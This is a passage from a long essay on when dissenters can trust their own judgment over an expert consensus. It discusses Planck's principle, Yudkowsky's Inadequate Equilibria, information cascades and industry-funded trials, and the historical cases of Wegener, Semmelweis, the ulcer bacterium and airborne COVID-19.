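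The reception of natural selection is also a problem for Planck, because scientists who had grown up with the idea turned away from it. Larson, in *Reception of Darwinism*, writes that virtually every biologist accepted evolution by 1880, but that natural selection, Darwin's account of how it happens, then lost ground to other explanations. Scientific American offers a different reason for the resistance: many scientists were religious and believed that God was guiding evolution. This fits the pattern better, because it explains why people accepted evolution and still opposed natural selection, whereas a general dislike of new ideas would apply to both.

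These studies cover only new theories that succeeded, so they would miss any true theory that older scientists had permanently suppressed. They also can't show whether older scientists are worse judges, because that depends on how they treat false new theories too. Suppose older scientists reject 40% of true new theories and 90% of false ones, while younger scientists reject 20% and 45%. The older scientists reject true theories twice as often, but the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 0.44 for both groups, so a dissenter has no reason to discount the older scientists' rejections more than the younger ones'.

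### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied ordinary research rather than scientific revolutions. Their sample included 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, an algorithm found other papers on the same topic. This divided the scientists' work into 3,076 small subfields. The study compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists, matched for age and other characteristics, had not died.

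One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. His 1998 paper on yeast in *Science* was matched with, among others, a paper on hepatitis C in the same journal and year, by a scientist who had received his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz and was still alive. If research on yeast changed after 2003 in a way that research on hepatitis C didn't, Herskowitz's death may have been the cause. The comparison is more convincing because the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until the deaths.

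After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the extra papers came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before. These newcomers addressed the subfield's main questions but drew on newer work from elsewhere and seldom built on the star's own papers. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers.

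The stars don't seem to have kept these outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before the stars died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and three edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge those stars. Fewer outsiders also seemed to come in when the star's collaborators held influential positions, but those results were not always statistically significant.

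Azoulay and colleagues say their results support Planck's remark, but the results don't support the version about age. Stars who died younger account for most of the effect, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. A theory about eminence fits these results much better, and *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also suggests that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) considers another possible cause, using the records of 3 million scientists to examine whether those who keep moving into unfamiliar fields become less attached to the literature they trained on.

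None of this shows that the stars were wrong. The newcomers' papers were influential, but Azoulay and colleagues say this doesn't mean that they contradicted what the subfield believed. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, but wrote papers in the star's subfield instead of elsewhere. A dissenter could reasonably conclude that a subfield with a dominant star gets less outside scrutiny than it should. But an 8.6% change in how much outsiders publish in a subfield doesn't come close to explaining why most of a profession would believe something false.

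### When the test measures the wrong thing

A much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, seemed to vindicate Planck. According to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), the researchers analyzed the work of more than 12 million scientists from 1960 to 2020. They found that as scientists age, they become better at connecting existing ideas and less likely to produce "disruptive" work that replaces those ideas.

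The finding depends on how the researchers measured disruption. Their index is based on whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the older work it cited. If most cite it alone, the paper is treated as having replaced its predecessors. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that three later papers are enough for a paper to count as disruptive. If two cite the paper alone and one also cites its references, it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

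Larrègue and Gingras also recalculated the results by country from the study's own data. The most disruptive countries were Iraq, with 57.5% of papers scoring positive, and Nigeria, with 56%. China had 26.9%, although the average career age of scientists in each of the three countries was between 5.2 and 5.5 years. Larrègue and Gingras doubt that Iraq is producing scientific breakthroughs at twice China's rate. They suggest that the index may instead reflect differences in citation habits, such as citing local work in place of internationally known papers.

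The *Science* study also claimed that American scientists began citing older work because the United States ended mandatory retirement for academics in 1994. But the difference from Britain was only about 0.3 years and statistically significant in just two of the years studied. Larrègue and Gingras add that the average age of cited papers has long been rising worldwide.

Their criticism doesn't show that older scientists are as open to new ideas as younger ones. According to Diverse Education, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya tracked when new terms appeared in biomedical papers and found that scientists earlier in their careers were more likely to try out newer ideas. But trying out an idea is different from judging it correctly. Azoulay and colleagues used a similar index to conclude, against Planck, that the newcomers' work was not radically disruptive, so that finding needs the same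 caution.

### Scoring an invented theory

Suppose the dietician drops the bribery story and proposes a more ordinary explanation. Her colleagues have run ten studies of chocolate and schizophrenia, each with 5,000 people, and none found a danger. All ten relied on questionnaires about what people eat. She thinks heavy chocolate eaters are embarrassed and say they eat little, which hides the harm.

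| Test | What she can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Shopping records show that 40% of heavy eaters report eating little | Pass |
| Strong enough | Misreporting would hide the danger from some studies, but probably not from all ten | Fail |
| Right direction | It mixes heavy eaters with light ones, so a dangerous food looks safer | Pass |
| Pattern in the field | Dieticians who use shopping records agree with her more often, but most of them already did before they switched | Unclear |
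| Spares the dissenter | Her own investigation used shopping records | Pass |
| Refutable | She will give up the theory if repeating the studies with shopping records still shows no danger | Pass |

The failure does more damage than a score of four passes out of six suggests. Suppose half of all people eat a lot of chocolate, and that this doubles their risk of schizophrenia from 1% to 2%. If everyone reported their intake honestly, each study would have about an 83% chance of detecting the effect. If 40% of the heavy eaters said they eat little, the risk among people who report eating little would rise to about 1.3%, while the risk among those who report eating a lot would stay at 2%. This smaller difference would reduce each study's chance of detecting the effect to about 42%.

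The theory helps her a great deal, because misreporting raises the chance that all ten studies would miss a real danger from about 1 in 50 million to about 1 in 200. But if chocolate is harmless, we should expect ten studies to find nothing. Even if she is completely right about the questionnaires, the studies still count against her claim by about 170 to 1, which far outweighs the odds of 4 to 1 from her own investigation.

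## Can bad incentives lead a whole field into error?

Faulty questionnaires can explain an error in one set of studies, but bad incentives might explain much more, because the same rewards affect everyone in a profession and can do so for decades. Yudkowsky develops this idea at length in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He starts from financial markets, where he thinks modern civilization makes its best estimates, and asks what is missing elsewhere.

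### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

A market is efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict whether its prices will rise or fall on average. Traders can buy a share they think is underpriced or short one they think is overpriced, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. If they're right, either trade earns them a profit and pushes the price towards the right level. Yudkowsky therefore accepts the market's price for Microsoft stock almost without question.

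Houses are different because nobody can short a house. Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect a crash. The fools bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers are right about the crash, but they can't bring prices down. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, because nobody can profit from knowing that its prices are wrong.

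Adequacy is about results other than profit. A medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has left no known opportunity of that kind unused. If researchers choose projects that bring them citations and funders choose projects that bring them prestige, a cheap way to save lives that brings neither will go unused. Fixing this takes both a funder and a qualified researcher, so one altruist in either role can't do it alone.

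Incentives affect how much we should infer from experts' silence. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and standard light boxes hadn't helped. He found no study of much brighter lighting, but put up about 130 bulbs at home and reports that she mostly recovered. Suppose he had initially given the idea a 50% chance of working. If doctors had a 90% chance of discovering and publicizing such a treatment that worked, their silence should have lowered his estimate to 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, their silence should have lowered it to 44%.

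But as far as he knew, doctors had not rejected the idea. Incentives can easily explain why nobody tried something, but it is harder to explain why most of a profession examined a claim and got it wrong.

### How systems get stuck

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision gain little from making it well. For example, a scientist who carefully repeats someone else's experiment does useful work, but the original discoverer gets most of the credit.

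In another, someone has important information but can't pass it on credibly. The owner of a used car knows whether it is sound, but would call it sound either way. If a good car is worth $10,000 and the risk of getting a bad one makes buyers offer only $8,000, some owners of good cars stop selling. The remaining cars are worse on average, so offers fall further. Yudkowsky thinks people with a genuine warning about medicine have the same trouble as honest car sellers, because so many others raise false alarms.

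He puts most weight on bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing their own behavior while everyone else carries on as before. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities reward them for publishing there, and universities reward this because the best work appears there. A university that ignored the journals would hire weaker researchers, and a young researcher who ignored them might not find a job. They might all prefer another system, but they would have to switch together.

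### Infants who can't digest food

The book's main medical example involves infants who need nutrition through a vein because they can't digest food. For decades, the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these infants developed liver disease. Yudkowsky quotes a comparison in which 18 of 49 infants on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, versus 4 of 42 on Omegaven, a fish-oil product.

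He attributes the slow adoption of fish oil to all three kinds of failure. A large trial would have helped infants but brought little fame to the researchers who ran it. Specialists who understood the problem had to compete for attention with people who were indignant about other issues. A doctor who used an unapproved formula could lose their job, and a hospital that allowed it could face a lawsuit.

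In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Omegaven for children who already have the liver disease. This supports Yudkowsky's medical opinion, but the evidence was weaker than his figures suggest. The studies compared children on fish oil with past patients on soybean oil, and the FDA (2018) said they were neither designed nor large enough to show that fish oil was better. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (2021) points out that infants on soybean oil received three times as much fat as those on fish oil, so some of the benefit may have come from the lower dose. The same problem affects a result in *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (2025), where the disease cleared up in 75% of infants on fish oil and 6% of those on soybean oil.

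Yudkowsky also writes that in 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could provide the right formula. But Texas Children's (2018), a Houston hospital, says it had also been giving infants Omegaven for over a decade, under compassionate-use rules for unapproved drugs.

Specialists in infant nutrition ran these studies and campaigned for the approval. The medical system was slow to act on what some experts already believed, but the delay doesn't show that the profession shared a false belief.

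### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky opens the book with a case where he thought the experts were wrong. He once needed a growth rate for a fully developed economy, but refused to use Japan's because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged". He believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in real growth.

A friend whom Yudkowsky calls John asked how he could know this. Japan also had an aging population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain its slump. John had also caught Yudkowsky making confident mistakes.

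Yudkowsky had read economists who criticized the bank, especially Scott Sumner, and had watched whose short-term predictions came true. He had not worked out a better policy himself. He argues that finding the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometer race, which is much easier than winning it.

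The Bank of Japan's mistake could persist even with trillions of dollars at stake, because only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. Investors who spot the mistake can't correct it, and they can't profit from it because share prices already reflect it. Yudkowsky concluded that neither competence nor incompetence at the bank would be very surprising, so he saw no need to distrust the critics' arguments just because the bank disagreed.

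In 2013, the Bank of Japan had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and was under pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe. It set out to double the money supply. *Inadequacy and Modesty* presents what followed as confirmation. Japan's real output (adjusted for inflation) grew by 2.3%, when it had supposedly been trending downward.

In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), Matthew Barnett checked this against official figures. Real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the recession that followed the financial crisis. It grew by about 2% that year, but he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, and little effect on unemployment. The bank did not achieve lasting 2% inflation, its target, until at least 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but he attributed this to a sales tax increase.

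He complained that Yudkowsky had got this case wrong, and that it was one of Yudkowsky's two main examples of knowing better than experts. He did not say the bank was wrong to create more money, and he knew of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner.

Sumner replied that the policy probably did raise real output for a time, though "trillions" seemed excessive. He noted that Japanese shares had responded as if the policy was working, and that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the 2006 boom. The working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so even steady output growth could be a sign of success. He thought the criticism showed only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

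Other readers said that the bank had never created enough inflation to test the advice. Matthew Barnett answered that the bank had clearly changed course, and that even partly correcting a trillion-dollar mistake should have had noticeable effects.

### Was the advice right, and was the explanation?

The advice to create more money was probably right, but the benefits look smaller than Yudkowsky claimed. Leika Kihara reports that the bank, in a review published in December 2024, estimated that the policy raised the level of output by an average of 1.3% to 1.8%. In an economy of about $5 trillion, that is $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or less than $1 trillion over eleven years. An earlier or bolder policy might have achieved more.

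But the bank was judging its own work. Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation, BOJ study says* (2024) notes that the bank's studies generally favor its past policies. According to Arab News Japan's *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024), economists thought the review had not properly analyzed the side effects.

The advice has been only partly tested. The Bank of Japan created a great deal of money, but Hargreaves Lansdown's *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* reports the bank's conclusion that this was not effective enough to anchor inflation at 2%. The government also increased public spending in 2013 and raised the sales tax in 2014, so a graph of output can't isolate the effect of the money. The stock market is better evidence, because shares rose as soon as investors learned of the plan. But a weaker yen would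 have raised exporters' profits whether or not the rest of the economy benefited.

Even strong growth figures could not have confirmed the error theory, because faster growth would have shown that the bank had been too cautious, but not why. Its governors had no bonus for growth before or after 2013, yet the policy changed completely. So something other than the lack of a reward must have caused the mistake, though that lack may have allowed it to last.

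Yudkowsky didn't claim to know what that was. His readers suggested an ideological fear of inflation, the difficulty of bold action by committee, and Sumner's idea that central banks worry about needing a bailout if their holdings grow too large. An error theory has to explain the direction of the error. Each suggestion could explain why the bank created too little money instead of too much, but the absence of a bonus alone can't.

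Yudkowsky was not rejecting a consensus of economists either. Nobel laureates had criticized the Bank of Japan, as had Ben Bernanke, a leading expert on monetary policy, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that the bank should create more money. Someone who just followed well-regarded economists could have reached much the same view.

### When experts follow each other

Sensible people can agree on something false if they see each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Economists call this an information cascade.

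Suppose 100 dieticians announce one after another whether a food is safe. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first two announce what their own evidence suggests. If they agree, the third should agree with them, even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

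Each pair has a 49% chance of both being right and a 9% chance of both being wrong. Everyone else follows the first pair to agree, so the profession settles on the wrong answer 9 times in 58, or about 16% of the time. If all 100 had announced only what their own evidence suggested, the majority would be wrong less than one time in 40,000.

A consensus formed this way is only as strong evidence as two independent opinions, or odds of about 5.4:1. The dietician began with odds of 4:1 for her claim about chocolate. Even after proving that her colleagues' consensus was a cascade, she should think the claim only 42% likely.

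The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. They paid participants to guess in turn which of two urns a set of draws had come from. Each participant saw one private draw and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. The payments rewarded participants for guessing correctly, not for revealing their draws, so copying earlier guesses was often their best choice.

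Cascades are fragile, though. If a dietician has a test that is right 90% of the time, its result gives her odds of 9:1, which outweighs the 5.4:1 from her colleagues. A cascade is therefore a poor explanation for a consensus that has survived many new studies, unless those studies share a flaw or people have ignored them.

### When careless methods spread

Incentives can also make the evidence worse. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated competing laboratories. Careful laboratories reported fewer false discoveries but finished fewer studies. Journals preferred new positive results, and the laboratories that published most were the most likely to start new ones that copied their methods.

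In the model, a laboratory's rate of false positives depends on its statistical power *W* (its chance of detecting a real effect) and its effort *e*:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

At 80% power, the false-positive rate is 5% when effort is 75 and 67% when effort is 1. If one hypothesis in ten is true, this drop in effort raises the share of positive results that are false from 36% to 88%.

Effort fell steadily in the simulations, although nobody in the model cheated or was deliberately careless. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even when laboratories faced heavy penalties for results that failed to replicate.

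A simulation can show only that incentives might have this effect. Smaldino and McElreath also examined reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was about 24%, and it had not improved despite decades of complaints. This suggests that poor methods can persist for a long time, but not that they have been getting steadily worse, as they do in the model.

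The model gives people a reason to doubt a profession that believes in a surprising effect because of a few published studies. It is less useful to the dietician, whose colleagues deny an effect. If journals reward striking discoveries, somebody should have been eager to publish an alarming study of chocolate. Low statistical power could still explain why honest researchers missed a small danger.

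### When the manufacturer pays for the trial

Researchers have measured the effects of money more directly. The latest version of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, from 2017, draws on 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies according to who sponsored them.

| What favored the sponsor's product | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
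| Results on whether it works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means sponsored studies favored the product 1.27 times as often as other studies. If other studies favored it half the time, sponsored ones did so about 64% of the time. The result for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

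Obvious flaws in the studies don't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomization and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same drugs with different sponsors, to check whether companies simply choose to test drugs that are likely to do well. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. In an example from ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac, another antidepressant, in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Differences in dosage, trial length and patients explained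 little of the overall pattern. Publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished, was important, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

Some invented figures illustrate how far a reader should discount a sponsored trial. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials favor 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favorable result then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If sponsors turned 27% of unfavorable results into favorable ones, sponsored trials would favor the drug 1.27 times as often as independent trials. A favorable result from a sponsored trial would still be evidence that the drug works, but much weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

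### Are outsiders any better?

Gregory Lewis argues that biased experts may still be better judges than a well-read layperson, and he extends this point to the drug industry. The industry's incentives may not perfectly reward finding the truth, but a company still expects to gain by finding a drug that works.

How well this reply works depends on the question. A company usually has to show that its drug works before it can sell it, so its interests partly align with finding the truth on that question. They align less on whether its drug is better than a rival's, as in the Effexor trials. Candy makers would gain nothing from proof that chocolate caused schizophrenia, but a dietician who proved it would become famous, so the profession's incentives are mixed even on that question.

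Outsiders have incentives too. A blogger can attract an audience by announcing that the experts are wrong, but few readers will reward a careful retraction. Yudkowsky's claim about Japanese output was easy to check, but Matthew Barnett's correction came more than five years after the chapter appeared.

An outsider's best opportunity may be a small problem that matters more to them than to any expert. Yudkowsky cared more about his wife's depression than any researcher did. He could try the lights for about $600 and see whether she improved, without having to persuade a journal or a funder. But one patient's recovery is weak evidence about anyone else, and he says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably.

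### Finding inadequacy everywhere

Yudkowsky warns that a person who relaxes their self-skepticism even slightly can come up with an inadequacy argument for almost anything. Someone who knows nothing about physics could dismiss physicists' views on the Higgs boson by arguing that academia is broken. A person who finds inadequacy wherever they look learns nothing about a particular field by finding it there.

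Yudkowsky tests one such explanation, the cynical claim that American hospitals kept using soybean oil because parents don't really care about their newborn babies. If that were true, few parents would have gone to much trouble to save them. But when it was illegal to sell Omegaven across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it in Boston. Yudkowsky adds that possible causes compete, because there is only so much failure to explain. A critic who has shown that the law kept Omegaven out of hospitals has less reason to suppose that parents were also heartless.

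His own record of second-guessing doctors is mixed. When his girlfriend had a headache and saw blobs of color on one side, he feared a stroke and worried that the emergency room was too slow, but she was having a migraine. A dermatologist once diagnosed his dandruff as eczema and prescribed a cream that didn't cure it. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered an antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely got rid of the problem. He decided to look up his doctors' advice on important questions, and to check his own conclusions before trusting them.

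## What do the dissenters who proved right show?

Yudkowsky's disputes with doctors were small, and mostly he was the only one who checked how they turned out. Dissenters usually cite more famous cases, in which colleagues mocked or ignored someone who saw what the whole profession had missed. The dissenters were right about continental drift, childbed fever, stomach ulcers and the airborne spread of COVID-19, but the popular explanations of why the experts were wrong often don't fit the facts.

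### Wegener and the drifting continents

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this, but they didn't agree on what to believe instead. Many Europeans thought that the Earth had shrunk as it cooled and that land connecting the continents had sunk beneath the sea. Americans generally thought that the continents and oceans had always been where they are now. The historian Naomi Oreskes writes in *Continental Drift* that three independent lines of evidence had already refuted the shrinking-Earth theory, so some geologists were looking for a replacement.

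Wegener pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, and to similar fossils and rock formations on different continents. Traces of an ancient ice age were scattered over almost half the Earth, including its hottest deserts. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* explains that these traces clustered around the South Pole on his map of the original landmass. Some of his other evidence was poor. He relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by many meters a year, hundreds of times too fast.

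The idea of continental drift was older than Wegener, contrary to the popular story in which specialists sneered at an outsider with a new idea. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces it back to a geographer who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and floods had torn America away from Europe and Africa. According to the physicist James Trefil, Germans debated Wegener's book widely, with theoretical geophysicists generally supporting him and hard-rock geologists opposing him. Wegener's own explanation of the experts' error, in the 1929 edition of his book, was less dramatic than the popular story. He complained that scientists still didn't understand that all the earth sciences had to contribute evidence about the planet's past.

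A more ordinary explanation for Wegener's rejection is that nobody knew what could move a continent. Trefil counts this as one of the two main objections to Wegener, along with doubts about his data. Oreskes calls the explanation false, because geologists did have mechanisms to discuss. John Joly suggested that heat from radioactivity periodically melted the layer beneath the continents. Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents in this layer carried the continents along, which is close to what geologists believe today. But Holmes himself warned that ideas invented to fit the requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported them.

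Oreskes's better argument is that American geologists were much less strict about their own explanations. In 1933, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis explained the shared fossils by supposing that narrow strips of land had risen between the continents and later sunk. The fossils were the only evidence for these strips, so the idea was ad hoc, but American geologists widely accepted it.

She attributes their hostility to three earlier commitments. They thought good scientists weighed several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have started from his conclusion. They used a model of the Earth's crust that had given very precise predictions across the United States, and drift seemed to contradict it. And they interpreted the distant past by assuming that it resembled the present, which was harder if continents had moved between climates.

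This explanation fits the fact that Europeans were more receptive to drift, though they had the same fossils and the same unproven mechanisms. *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the anti-Wegener papers at a well-known 1926 symposium didn't justify rejecting every form of drift. If that is right, American geologists had less excuse than some historians think.

New evidence eventually settled the matter. In the 1950s, British geophysicists studying magnetism in old rocks found signs that the continents had moved. Other scientists then predicted that if the sea floor spreads while the Earth's magnetic field keeps reversing, sea-floor rocks should show parallel magnetic stripes. Measurements had confirmed this by 1966, and within a few years plate tectonics was the central theory of geology. A critic of Oreskes on johnmilsom.online argues that maps of the sea floor from the 1930s were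 far too poor to have led anyone to that theory. If so, more open-minded geologists could have given Wegener a fairer hearing but would still have had to wait for proof.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

Between 1841 and 1846, about 10% of the mothers in the doctors' maternity clinic at the Vienna General Hospital died, mostly of childbed fever. In the midwives' clinic next door, about 4% did. Ignaz Semmelweis, a young doctor there, concluded in 1847 that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. He made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 little more than 1% of the mothers in their clinic died. Many doctors blamed childbed fever on bad air, which couldn't easily explain why neighboring clinics differed so much.

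The popular error theory about those who rejected Semmelweis's ideas is that they were vain. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) write in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that Semmelweis's colleagues resented his brash manner and the implication that they were harming their patients. Semmelweis came to see their opposition as a moral failing, and in the early 1860s he published open letters calling some of the professors who rejected his theory murderers.

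Guilt made it harder for doctors to accept the theory, but they could overcome it. Gustav Michaelis, an obstetrician in Kiel, accepted the theory and adopted the chlorine wash, even though the theory was as painful for him as for anyone in Vienna. He killed himself in 1848, apparently out of remorse for the patients he had infected.

Semmelweis also faced less dramatic obstacles. Nobody had yet shown that germs cause disease, so he couldn't say what the doctors were carrying. He didn't publish his book until 1861, and before then many doctors knew his theory only from other people's short reports. They thought he blamed childbed fever on corpses alone, which didn't fit the cases they had seen in places where nobody dissected any. The surgeon David Gorski, writing for Science-Based Medicine, cites the medical historian Sherwin Nuland's view that Semmelweis might have met less hostility if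 he had explained himself better and antagonized fewer people.

Gorski also notes that doctors received the findings much more favorably in England than on the continent. English doctors had no less reason to feel guilty, but many of them already thought childbed fever was contagious. Doctors' existing beliefs therefore explain this difference better than vanity does.

But the missing mechanism doesn't fully excuse the doctors who refused to wash their hands. Handwashing is cheap, and a hospital could have tried it for a few months without accepting any theory of disease. Jimenez and colleagues say the profession didn't accept the importance of handwashing until more than 20 years after Semmelweis died in 1865. By then, Louis Pasteur and others had found the bacteria.

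### Marshall, Warren and the "Acid Mafia"

In the early 1980s, most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, had noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Warren and Barry Marshall, a doctor new to the field, then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers (Thagard 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*). In 1983, the Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting, but not Marshall's. He later drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), though not an ulcer.

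Walter Peterson, one of the skeptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia". Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* describes a medical elite who were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise". The opposition may have had a motive, since the acid-reducing drugs Tagamet and Zantac were among the most widely prescribed in the world, and patients who were never cured kept needing them.

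Kimball Atwood, a doctor, called this story of suppression a myth in a 2004 essay for *Skeptical Inquirer*. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy*, he points out that the acid theory had good evidence behind it. Acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, and the ulcers typically returned when patients stopped treatment.

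Atwood grants that some scientists are dogmatic or have conflicts of interest, but he doesn't think this delayed the discovery. Earlier researchers had no safe and simple way to take samples from a living patient's stomach, and didn't know how to grow such demanding bacteria. Even Warren and Marshall's laboratory failed more than 30 times, and it succeeded only because one culture stayed in the incubator longer than usual over an Easter holiday.

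The dates support Atwood. The 100-patient study, published in 1984, showed only that the bacteria and ulcers often occurred together, and the bacteria might have thrived in stomachs that were already damaged. In a 1988 trial, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. Critics replied that bismuth, which many of these patients had taken, might have healed the ulcers in some other way. In 1993, Austrian researchers tested antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid reducer and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics the next year.

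The theory that money made doctors resist doesn't easily explain this timing, because Zantac was still one of the world's best-selling drugs when they stopped resisting. It does correctly predict that gastroenterologists would resist more than bacteriologists, but Thagard explains this difference without appealing to money. Bacteriologists only had to accept a new kind of bacteria, while gastroenterologists had to give up a theory that seemed to explain ulcers and a treatment that seemed to work.

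In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before 1954 and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory of ulcers. They suggest this happened because early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others couldn't repeat their results, and surgery that reduced acid seemed to work. Many writers instead blame a 1954 study for the theory's rejection over the next 30 years. In that study, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, because his method couldn't detect the spiral kind.

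### How COVID-19 spreads

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that COVID-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called it misinformation to say otherwise. It said the virus spread on surfaces and in large droplets that soon fell to the ground. Many aerosol scientists, who study particles floating in air, disagreed. The consensus was therefore among public health institutions and infection-control specialists, not everyone with relevant expertise.

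The dissenters pointed to outbreaks in which one person infected many others in a shared room. Later evidence included infections in quarantine hotels between people who had never been in a room together.

Jimenez and colleagues trace the official view back to Charles Chapin, an American health officer. For centuries, people had blamed bad air for diseases such as cholera and malaria. In 1910, Chapin argued that most contagious diseases spread through contact or droplets instead. One of his reasons was that people infect those close to them much more easily than those farther away. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. We should therefore expect more infection at close range on either theory, so this pattern has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is hardly any evidence for droplets.

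Others made the same mistake for decades. When the US military reduced crowding in barracks and fewer soldiers fell ill, the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir and his collaborators took this as support for droplet transmission. Experts demanded much stronger evidence for airborne spread. To demonstrate it for tuberculosis, researchers piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three a month became infected, but none did in a second group that received the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. That was in 1962, and most experts didn't accept that measles was airborne until the 1980s.

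Jimenez and colleagues think that money and pride may also have played a part. Accepting that the virus was airborne would have meant that governments and hospitals had to pay for ventilation and better masks, and it would have embarrassed officials who had called the idea misinformation. However, the paper's direct evidence of embarrassment is one unnamed adviser's private remark about needing to save face.

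Their account of Chapin's mistake is a much better error theory. The evidence for it is in publications much older than the dispute, and the mistake would make experts underrate airborne spread. The aerosol scientists, who had learned about floating particles from another field, were among the first to disagree. But several members of the team had argued for airborne transmission in 2020, so they were explaining why other people had rejected their advice. They looked for studies that contradicted their account, but a historian who took no part in the dispute would be a better judge of it.

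The WHO changed its position gradually. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020, said in April 2021 that spread through aerosols was important, and used the word "airborne" on one of its web pages in December 2021. By then, people had been infected in hospitals despite surgical masks, and more contagious variants had made long-distance spread easier to detect.

Chapin was himself a dissenter who largely won. He was right that many diseases people blamed on the air spread in other ways, but his success made it harder for later experts to recognize the ones that were airborne.

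### How often did colleagues really ridicule them?

Four famous cases can't show how scientists usually treat colleagues who are ahead of them, because people remember the cases that make good stories. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a viral list of scientists supposedly ridiculed and later proved right, and found that only about a third fit that description.

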